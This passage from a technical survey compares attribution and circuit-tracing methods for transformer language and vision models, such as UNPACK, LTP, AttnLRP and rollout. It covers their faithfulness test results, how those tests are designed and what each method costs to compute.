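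Ferrando and Voita also found that patching results can depend heavily on the replacement prompt. In another GPT-2 task, the model is given a sentence saying that something lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must complete the second year with a number above 32. The original patching study replaced the first year with one ending in 01. The model still has to compare numbers, and the same heads remained important according to the route scores. Those heads became less important when the replacement year ended in 00.

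### Queries, keys and values as separate routes

UNPACK, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, traces credit through MLP blocks as well and records which input of a head it passed through. It treats the two kinds of block alike, because the outputs of heads and MLP blocks both have the form

output = Σᵢ φ(S)ᵢ Uᵢ,

where Uᵢ is a value vector or a neuron's output weights, S contains the scores that decide how much of each to use, and φ is the softmax or the activation function.

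UNPACK begins with each component's direct contribution to the logit, minus its average contribution over the vocabulary. It then works backward in two steps:

- It divides a component's credit among the terms of its sum, according to how much each one added in the relevant direction. This is the readout direction at the start and the component's own output direction further back. Terms that point the other way get negative credit.
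- It divides each term's credit among the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's output weights are fixed parameters, so all its credit follows its pre-activation. For a head, one third goes to the components that built the query, one third to those that built the key and one third to those that built the value.

The steps repeat until the credit reaches the embeddings. In the hat example, the head contributes 3.6 to "blue", and its query comes from the second "Ben". UNPACK would give that name a third of the credit, or 1.2, compared with 0.20 from AttnLRP and nothing from methods that freeze the attention weights. Changing the name would lower the logit by 3.2, so UNPACK's value is the closest of these, but its one-third share is a fixed choice and doesn't measure how much the query mattered.

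UNPACK also limits the large scores that arise when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Whenever it divides by a sum, it makes the divisor at least 0.8 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. Without this floor, its token rankings on a sample of 15 texts were no better than chance.

However, the floor can remove a lot of credit. The inputs to the example's neuron are 2 and −1.0, so the floor raises the divisor from 1.0 to 2.4, and the neuron passes back 1.67 and −0.83 instead of 4 and −2. If we start from the logit, the head's total is then 1.75 − 0.83, or 0.92. UNPACK would count the head as supporting the prediction, although removing it raises the logit.

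### How UNPACK's component scores did

Chen and colleagues first tested whether they could predict which components other blocks depend on. For each component, they measured how strongly its output affects the scores S in later blocks. For later attention blocks, they measured how much the component's contribution varies across positions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. For later MLP blocks, they measured the length of the component's contribution to the pre-activations.

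They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later attention blocks, or all later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They tested five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks.

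These correlations are high, but Chen and colleagues tested only five components from each layer and chose them to cover the range of scores. A random sample would probably include more components with similar scores and give a lower correlation. The interaction scores come directly from splitting the residual stream, before UNPACK divides any credit, so the result supports the split but doesn't test the one-third rule or the floor.

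A second experiment did test the credit rules, using connections in the indirect-object circuit that Kevin Wang and others had established by patching. In this circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from copying the repeated name to the output. For 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the receiving head and ranked the earlier heads by credit along the relevant route.

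| Sending heads | Receiving heads | Route | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | Name-mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token | S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction | S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token | Induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name-mover heads' queries, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. An attention map can show that a name-mover head attends to "Mary", but not that earlier heads caused this by changing its query.

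Each rank is that of the highest-ranked head in its group, excluding first-layer heads, which get high credit on nearly every prompt. With the same exclusion, UNPACK also recovered four groups of connections in the circuit for comparing years, with the highest-ranked member of each group in the top four. The ranks of individual members varied much more. Of the six heads that patching had identified as inputs to one MLP block, one ranked 2nd and another 31st.

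### Sending the target backward

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, moves the readout vector backward through the model instead of dividing a score at each step. This produces a vector called an "effective target" at every point in the residual stream. The dot product of the effective target with any vector added at that point gives the added vector's contribution to the logit. One backward pass produces the effective targets for the whole model, so scoring another head or neuron requires only another dot product.

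In the two-token example, the effective target after attention is (−1, 5), the same weights as in the earlier frozen linear map. The head's output is (1.5, 0.25), so its traced score, the dot product of the two vectors, is −0.25.

In a real model, LTP also sends part of the target through the queries, keys and gates. By default, half goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while each of a gated neuron's two factors gets half. AttnLRP uses the same proportions, and LTP also uses AttnLRP's softmax approximation, so the two methods should give similar scores at these settings. Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in their comparison.

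They ranked the heads and neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then restored them in order, highest-ranked first, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The figures are areas under these probability curves, apparently on a scale where 100 is the full model's probability.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | 34.7 | 29.2 |
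| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads by size of activation | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. The paper reports that LTP has the highest total faithfulness on both tasks, but in its figures, simply ranking heads by activation size scores higher on indirect objects. In the opposite test, removing the top components chosen by any of the methods reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero, so the test hardly distinguishes between the methods.

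A score above 100 is also hard to interpret. It means the restored components predicted the answer more confidently than the complete model, presumably because components that reduce confidence in the answer were still missing. Such a score is evidence that LTP finds components with a strong positive effect, but a circuit that is more confident than the model doesn't reproduce its behaviour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) caps such scores at the full model's level for this reason.

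A comparison with activation patching gives better evidence for LTP. It covered all 1,024 heads of the Llama model on 200 indirect-object prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Across all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

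Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights on the different paths. Token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the values and on the ungated factor in each neuron. Scores for heads and neurons were best with about 20% on those paths and the rest on queries, keys and gates. So the best settings for finding important words may not be the best for finding the components that used them. These results come from one set of factual prompts, and a broader search might give different settings.

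### LRP scores in place of gradients

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP with attribution patching on eight language models. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output between two prompts by the gradient of the prediction. RelP keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with the corresponding LRP weight, computed with attention weights and normalisation held fixed.

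On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, the scores for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching results, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Changing how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps can therefore bring component scores much closer to activation patching results.

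### Changing neurons in Phi-1.5

Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find important neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, and then changed them. The model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one neuron in layer 17 stood out in the relevance scores. The texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its output weights raised the logits of words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

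A second prompt, "Children love to eat sugar and", led them to a neuron in layer 18 that promotes words about sweets. When they switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and ran the model on "Ice bears live in the", it continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a different neuron in layer 17, which responds to dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

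The experiment shows that AttnLRP can locate neurons with a recognisable effect, which an attention map or rollout can't do. It is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at "Arctic", because a neuron that promotes words about sweets will push the output toward sweets if amplified enough, whatever the original mechanism was. Switching off only the cold neuron, and comparing the result with switching off other neurons, would better test its role in the original answer.

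### Replacing MLP blocks with trained features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of important neurons can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its artificial neurons, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features, which tends to give each feature a clearer meaning.

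For a given prompt, the method freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors and adds error terms so that the substitute matches the model's output exactly. Each feature's pre-activation is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. When the model wrote "DAG" to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initial letters.

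However, the graph describes the substitute, which may not work the way the model does. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the model on only 50% of a set of prompts that the model had answered correctly but without high confidence. In tests that removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

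The error terms can also hide the mechanism. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

Freezing the attention weights also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended and chose (B), 1945, the graph traced the choice to features at the (B) option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. UNPACK's query and key routes address this kind of question, though Chen and colleagues have tested them only on much simpler tasks.

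It is also unclear how often trained features are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to the original neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as it chose verbs to agree with their subjects. They kept the top-ranked neurons and replaced all other neurons' activations with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from trained features.

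Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations. When Arora and colleagues tested this with integrated gradients, using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron a more natural unit of computation than an entry of the output vector.

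The vision study found a large advantage for trained features. On one image classifier, circuits of features scored 94.1% for faithfulness, compared with 61.4% for circuits of raw units. But those units appear to be entries of the residual stream, which have the same drawback as entries of an MLP output, so the comparison doesn't show whether features would also beat MLP neurons in image models.

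## Do the fuller methods give more faithful explanations?

Achtibat and colleagues made the widest direct comparison of attention maps and relevance propagation when they introduced AttnLRP. They scored each method by the area between its two perturbation curves. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher scores are better. For text, they used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which either predicted the next word of a Wikipedia article or classified film reviews. For images, they used the vision transformer ViT-B-16 on 3,200 ImageNet photographs.

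In the table, CP-LRP is relevance propagation with frozen attention weights. Gradient-weighted rollout is the simpler method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before combining the layers.

| Method | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Llama 2, film reviews | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rollout | −3.49 | −0.64 | 1.31 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
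| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | not tested | not tested | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 |

Rollout did worse than random scores on both text tasks. Removing the tokens it ranked lowest hurt predictions more than removing those it ranked highest. Rollout's drift toward early tokens probably explains this, since the next word of an article usually depends more on recent words than on the first few.

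Weighting the attention by gradients closes 92% of the faithfulness gap between rollout and AttnLRP on Wikipedia text, and 72% on film reviews. On Wikipedia text, it even beats CP-LRP, which traces the prediction back through every MLP block and residual connection. However, gradient-weighted rollout isn't purely an attention map, because its gradients also reflect the MLP blocks.

On images, gradient weighting closes only 26% of the gap, and the choice of rule matters more than how much of the model a method covers. CP-LRP with the epsilon rule passes through every MLP block but scores slightly below gradient-weighted rollout. The gamma rule more than doubles CP-LRP's score while covering the same parts of the model. AttnLRP also covers the queries and keys, which adds only 0.13 to the score. The pattern was similar on two larger vision transformers. AttnLRP scored 7.17 and 6.06, CP-LRP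 with the gamma rule came within 0.2 of it, and rollout scored 1.41 and 1.90.

KernelSHAP also does well on images, without using the model's internals. It estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly hidden copies of the input. It scored 4.71 on ViT-B-16, well above every method in the table except the two that use the gamma rule.

### Finding the answer in a passage

Achtibat and colleagues also tested the explanations against a known target, the location of the correct answer in a passage. They gave two language models passages and questions from SQuAD v2, kept the questions the models answered correctly, and checked whether the highest-scoring token was inside the answer. They also measured the overlap between the answer and all the tokens with positive scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

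| Method | Mixtral 8x7B, top token | Mixtral 8x7B, overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top token | Flan-T5-XL, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3% | 0.09 | 3% | 0.08 |
| Rollout | 5% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 91% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 86% | 0.83 | 88% | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 50% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 96% | 0.72 | 94% | 0.84 |

Gradient-weighted rollout usually ranks the right token first, but it also gives positive scores to many irrelevant tokens, which explains its low overlap. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. It has the best overlap on Mixtral but scored only 3.31 on Wikipedia text and −0.20 on film reviews in the removal test. So a method that works when the evidence is in one place may fail when the evidence is spread throughout the text.

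CP-LRP does almost as well as AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL but much worse on Mixtral, which has more nonlinear parts. Mixtral has gated neurons, and in each layer a small router selects which of several MLP blocks to use for each token and how to weight their outputs. Adding AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP raised the top-token accuracy from 50% to 70%. Then adding its rule for gated neurons raised the accuracy to 78%, and adding its rule for the routers raised it to 96%.

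This test assumes that the model used only the answer's location in the text, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite right. In the earlier example about Normandy, CP-LRP gave the most relevance to "Normandy" instead of "France", which counts as a miss. But the model has to match the place name in the question to find the answer, so a high score for that name may not be a mistake. Achtibat and colleagues use the test as a measure of plausibility and consider it good enough to show a trend.

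### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a similar test around grammar. They took about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the two verbs' logits. A method should give its highest score to the verb's subject, which they located with an automatic parser. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a subject ranked second counts as 0.5.

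| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Size of gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, frozen attention | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
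| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |

ALTI-Logit, which stops at the MLP blocks, is clearly the best method on both GPT-2 models. On the Llama models, AttnLRP leads by an even wider margin. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since most of the models' components are similar.

Gated neurons may help explain why AttnLRP beats LRP with frozen attention on Llama, since Llama has them, GPT-2 doesn't, and the two methods divide the neurons' relevance differently. They can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also beats LRP on BERT, which has no gated neurons. Arras and colleagues also examined five sentences with the smaller Llama model and found that ALTI-Logit gave a lot of importance to the marker that opens every text. This may be one reason why ALTI-Logit ranks the subject lower in Llama, but it wouldn't explain why LRP does badly on the same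 model.

The results also depend on how the maps are scored. When the score is instead the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject, LRP does slightly better than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small (0.367 against 0.342) and about the same on GPT-2 XL. Another measure counted the subject as correct if its score was positive, and every other token as correct if its score was zero or negative. ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP all did worse than random scores on this measure. Arras and colleagues concluded that its assumption, that only the subject should have a positive score, was wrong. In "These old keys are", for instance, "These" is also good evidence for a plural verb.

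That example also shows a limit of treating the subject as the right answer. The subject is the word a model ought to use, but if the model relied partly on "These", a faithful method would give that word some of the credit and score worse for it.

Errors in the labels can affect scores as much as the choice of method. In the original ALTI-Logit benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even if it belonged to another verb. They reported a score of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81. That difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model. The automatic parser also makes mistakes, but these should affect all the methods about equally.

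### Short sentences on GPT-2

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with three existing methods on GPT-2 small. They again removed tokens from both ends of each ranking by zeroing the tokens' embeddings. But they measured the predicted word's probability instead of its logit, so the areas are much smaller than those for Llama 2.

| Method | Area between curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
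| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random | −0.001 | 49% |

The 300 sentences had 8 to 45 tokens, and in each one GPT-2 gave a probability of at least 10% to an ordinary word. Without this filter, two thirds of the predictions would have been line breaks or punctuation, which become more likely as one destroys the context. The filter makes sense, but it limits the results to fairly confident predictions on short texts.

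UNPACK and Information Flow Routes are effectively tied, even though UNPACK explains one particular word and Information Flow Routes gives the same scores whichever word is being explained. The test only covers explanations of the model's top choice, and the tokens that most influence the final vector usually influence that choice too.

Another experiment in the same paper does show the difference. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences containing three different names and scored the third name's token twice, first as evidence for predicting that name and then for predicting the second name. The figures are percentages of the total positive credit in the sentence.

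| Method | Third name as evidence for itself | Third name as evidence for the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 |

CP-LRP came last in the removal test but separates the two cases most sharply here, so a removal test on the model's top prediction can miss a large difference between methods. These percentages don't show that CP-LRP is the better method, because there is no correct value to compare them with.

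The results can also depend on which quantity a method explains. GPT-2's logits are around −100, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Suppose the predicted word has a logit of −100 and the average word has −110. The predicted word is likely because its logit is 10 above average, but a method that conserves relevance has to divide −100 among the input tokens, so the most helpful tokens can get the most negative scores. When Chen and colleagues used the raw logit, AttnLRP had a positive area on only 6% of sentences. Subtracting the average logit raised this to 99%.

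### Tests in which rollout does well

Rollout's poor results on Llama 2 don't carry over to every model. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to questions from six visual reasoning benchmarks, and each method scored how much the image patches and words of the question contributed to the whole response. The researchers then restored or removed these inputs in order of their scores and recorded the probability of the original response. The table averages the results over the six benchmarks. Higher is better for restoring, and lower for removing.

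| Method | Image only, restoring | Image only, removing | Image and text, restoring | Image and text, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

When the researchers restored image patches, rollout did as well as AttnLRP on average and beat it on three of the six benchmarks. AttnLRP was better on all six when they removed patches instead. So rollout finds patches that help restore the response but seems to miss others that also support it.

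VTRACE, the researchers' own method, gave the best results and leaves out the MLP blocks. It scores the direct link between every pair of tokens from their weighted value vectors, then adds up the indirect routes by which an input can reach a later word through the words the model wrote in between. Without those indirect routes, its score for restoring images and text fell from 0.61 to 0.47, below rollout's. For long responses, following influence through the model's own reasoning may therefore matter more than following it through the MLP blocks.

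Two features of the test make the numbers harder to interpret. The model could always see the earlier words of its original response when predicting the next one, so it could often continue correctly even without the image. The comparison also doesn't include a random ranking, so we don't know how much of the 0.58 a random order would achieve.

Rollout looked even better in a study of factory inspection. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four image classifiers to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They zeroed pixels in order of their importance in the explanation, highest first, and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the steps. A lower score indicates a more faithful explanation. A small vision transformer explained with rollout scored 0.211, while the three other models, explained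 with a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

This compares model-method pairs, so we can't use it to determine which method is best on a given model. RISE, which runs the model on thousands of randomly masked images, is a better guide because Jia and colleagues applied it to all four classifiers. On the same trained copy of the vision transformer, RISE scored 0.093 and rollout scored 0.221.

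The ranking also reversed when the researchers blurred the pixels instead of zeroing them. Rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and one of the Grad-CAM models moved into first place with 0.559. Zeroing is arguably the better choice here, because zero stands for empty background on a wafer map, and blurring a small defect can leave part of it visible. But on photographs of other products, also tested with zeroing, the transformer with rollout had the worst removal score of the four pairs (0.770), even though its maps overlapped best with the actual defects (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others). An inspector would probably find rollout's map the most convincing of the four, although it was the least faithful by the removal test.

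### How much of the input a test keeps

On tests that use the scores themselves, and not only their order, a method can also do well just by giving high scores. In one such test, each token's score is the probability of keeping it, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and preserves more of the output. Huang and Chan found that on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while last-layer attention and the gradient methods kept between 17 and 21. Random scores did better on the test than all of these methods, with 0.132 against 0.089 for the best gradient method.

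Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, which they choose so that the average equals a set target. Suppose three tokens score 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.36, and the target is 0.5. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5 and keep their order. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

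With this correction, random scores fell to last place at preserving the output. Attention from the last layer did about as well as the gradient methods, averaging 0.49 against 0.50 to 0.51 on Llama and 0.46 against 0.46 to 0.47 on Mistral. Removing high-scoring tokens instead gave the gradient methods a clear advantage on Llama, 0.86 to 0.89 against 0.77. However, this advantage came entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.57 and the gradient methods 0.54 to 0.55.

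The study didn't include rollout or LRP, so it provides no direct evidence about the fuller methods. Its results do suggest that ordinary gradients are a weak baseline, so outperforming them means little. Unequal retention doesn't affect the tests of AttnLRP and UNPACK described earlier, because they remove the same number of tokens for every method at each step.

### What removal does to the model

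Those tests can still give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, which can make a method look better than it is. When Achtibat and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first on ViT-B-16, the average logit was 3.63 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and 5.57 for AtMan. The lower logit favors SmoothGrad, but removing its lowest-ranked pixels first gave practically the same average, 3.58, so the damage probably came from scattering zeroed pixels all over the image rather than from the ranking. Subtracting one curve from the other removes this false advantage, giving SmoothGrad −0.04 and AtMan 0.70.

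The inputs are still unnatural after the subtraction, so a model's output for half an image or a sentence full of zero vectors may have little to do with how it processed the original.

Removing a token also changes the attention weights, since the model recomputes them for the altered input. Huang and Chan therefore propose a second version of their test that holds the weights at their original values. In the two-token example, zeroing token 1 raises the logit by 1.5 with the weights held fixed and by 2.75 when they are recomputed. Methods that freeze the weights, such as CP-LRP, are designed to estimate the fixed-weight effect, but most benchmarks measure the effect with recomputed weights. This mismatch may explain some of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP, because AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to the queries and keys.

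A test of rankings is also coarse, because methods can get the same result while disagreeing about whether a token raises or lowers the logit. In the same example, if the attention weights adjust, the logit starts at 4.75 and becomes 1 without token 2, 7.5 without token 1, and 0 without both. Any method that ranks token 2 first has an area of (7.5 − 1)/3, or 2.17, and any method that ranks token 1 first has −2.17. Raw attention and ALTI-Logit rank token 1 first and get −2.17. Rollout, the slope rule and AttnLRP all get 2.17, but rollout gives token 1 a positive share, while the other two correctly give it a negative score.

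### Who ran the tests

Most of these comparisons come from researchers introducing a method, and their own method usually won. AttnLRP had the best removal scores in its own paper, UNPACK narrowly came first in its own test, and VTRACE won all 24 of its comparisons. This needn't be unfair, since researchers choose tests that fit their method's aims and know best how to set that method up. Achtibat and colleagues did tune several rival methods, including both versions of rollout, but they also chose AttnLRP's image rules using perturbation tests.

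Results are more useful when the testers didn't invent the method. Chen and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP, as AttnLRP's creators had. Yuan and colleagues found that AttnLRP beat rollout in 21 of 24 comparisons, though often by only a few hundredths. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, reported that it did worse than ALTI-Logit and LRP on GPT-2. I think there is good evidence that AttnLRP generally beats plain rollout. The evidence for any ranking among the fuller methods is much weaker, since the order changes with the model and the test.

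### Which part of the model brings the gain

Even if a fuller method is clearly more faithful than a simpler one, that doesn't show which addition was responsible. Rollout and AttnLRP, for example, differ in how they treat the residual connections, the value vectors, the MLP blocks, the attention weights and the choice of output. To isolate the effect of one of these, we need to compare two versions of a method that differ only in that.

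None of the head-to-head tests in this section does that for the residual connection. The best evidence comes from the position profiles of Herasimchyk and colleagues. Measuring each layer's residual share, while keeping the attention matrices the same, brought rollout much closer to the model's actual behaviour. Those profiles average over many texts, however, and results conflict on ranking the words of a single text. A measured share helped in GlobEnc's ablation, which used gradients as the standard, but hurt in a test that blanked out words. Measuring the share therefore seems well supported as a way to correct the drift toward early tokens, but unproven as a way to find the important words.

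In DecompX's ablation, the clearest test of the MLP block, including the block gave a solid gain on three classification tasks and almost none on the fourth. The grammar test gave the opposite result. ALTI-Logit and LRP both freeze the attention weights and the normalisation, but only LRP continues through the MLP blocks, and it ranked the subject lower than ALTI-Logit did on three of the four models tested with both. This comparison is less clean because the two methods also combine layers differently. The MLP blocks may do little to change which noun matters for a verb's number, in which case tracing the explanation through them would add mostly noise.

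When a method goes through the MLP blocks, the rule it uses there also matters. On Llama 2, AttnLRP's rule for gated neurons improved the scores about as much as its attention rules did.

Class-specificity made the largest difference in DecompX's ablation, where leaving out the classification head reduced faithfulness more than leaving out the MLP blocks on every task. Leaving out the head also removes the signs of the scores, so the ablation measures the combined effect of class-specificity and signs. The gain from rollout to gradient-weighted rollout on Wikipedia text looks even larger, from −3.49 to 9.79, but it can't be credited to class-specificity alone. The gradient makes the map depend on the predicted word, but it also gives more weight to the heads that matter and brings in the effect of later MLP blocks. Computing the gradients for a different word from the one the test measures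 could separate class-specificity from the other two changes. If the score stayed high, most of the gain would have come from something other than class-specificity. The near-tie between UNPACK and Information Flow Routes suggests this is possible.

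## What do these methods cost to run?

Attention weights take almost no extra work to obtain, but the fuller methods need extra computation and memory, and often special code for each type of model. The table compares the requirements for explaining one output, where n is the number of tokens, L the number of layers and d the width of the residual stream.

| Method | Passes through the model | Extra memory grows with |
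|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1 forward | L × n² |
| Removing each token in turn | n forward | nothing |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | L × n × d |
| LRP with checkpointing | 2 forward, 1 backward | √L × n × d |
| Forward decomposition | 1 forward, with n vectors at each position | n² × d |

Removing each of 1,000 tokens in turn takes 1,000 forward passes, while LRP with checkpointing takes three passes in total. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the gap widens for scores inside the model, because a removal experiment must be repeated for each layer, whereas LRP scores every layer as it works back to the input. KernelSHAP took so much computation that they ran it only on vision transformers.

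A backward pass uses values from every layer of the forward pass, so software normally stores them all. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches those layers. In a 64-layer model, for example, saving the residual stream at every eighth layer and recomputing eight layers at a time reduces the values held in memory from 64 layers' worth to about 16.

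### Attention matrices that the software never stores

Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout's running time grows with the square of the number of tokens, and attention flow's with the fourth power. A text ten times as long would therefore take 100 times as long with rollout and 10,000 times as long with flow. The rollout estimate is for a single output position, which only requires multiplying one row by each layer's matrix in turn, starting at the top layer. A map for all positions requires multiplying whole matrices, which with the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tokens.

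For long texts, a more practical problem is getting the attention matrices. Most language models now run on fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which compute the attention weights in small tiles and discard each tile after use. Rollout and flow therefore require a slower implementation that writes the weights out. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the weights for 10,000 tokens come to about 102 billion numbers, or 205 GB at two bytes each. Averaging the heads as soon as each layer finishes reduces the stored weights to 6.4 GB.

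Relevance propagation can avoid this problem. Inside the attention block, AttnLRP's rules give the same result as ordinary gradients multiplied by a half for the values and by a quarter for the queries and keys. FlashAttention's backward routine already computes those gradients tile by tile, so its results only need rescaling. Methods that freeze the attention weights keep only the gradient for the values.

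### Forward or backward?

A forward decomposition such as DecompX or DePass keeps a separate vector for every pair of a position and an input token. For 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that is 1,000 × 1,000 × 4,096, or about 4.1 billion numbers. At two bytes each, one layer takes 8.2 GB, which the code can free once it has computed the next layer. 10,000 tokens would take a hundred times as much, about 820 GB. If the MLP block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, dividing every neuron's output among the input tokens temporarily takes another 33 GB at 1,000 tokens, unless the code handles a few positions at a time.

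The decomposition also requires more arithmetic, because it sends up to n vectors per position through each weight matrix, while an ordinary forward pass sends one. The total is roughly that of n forward passes, or half that in a decoder, where a position holds parts only from itself and earlier tokens. This is comparable to removing each token in turn. Hong and colleagues describe DePass's overhead as minimal because the calculations can run in parallel. That is reasonable for the short factual prompts they used, but I don't think it would hold for a document of several thousand tokens.

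Tracking larger units saves memory. DePass accepts any set of components that add up to the original vectors, so one can treat each sentence as a single component. Tracking ten sentences instead of 1,000 tokens reduces the 8.2 GB to 82 MB. However, the explanation is coarser and, with DePass's softmax, the scores depend on the grouping.

Methods that freeze the model into a linear map give the same scores in either direction, so one can choose whichever takes less compute. With n tokens and K outputs to explain, the forward direction takes work proportional to n and the backward direction takes K backward passes. The backward direction therefore needs far less compute to explain one predicted word in a 1,000-token text, but the forward direction needs less to score a 20-token sentence for each of 50,000 vocabulary words. A single backward pass can also explain a weighted sum of outputs, such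 as the difference between two logits.

Whether a method computes forward or backward through the model affects running time most for maps that show how every position depends on every token. Modarressi and colleagues computed GlobEnc's maps for 256 examples in 5 seconds, while gradient-based maps took about 2 hours. The gradient-based maps take longer because they need the gradient of every entry in every position's vector. Explaining a single prediction with a gradient takes only one backward pass, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are slow in general.

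### What extra arithmetic buys

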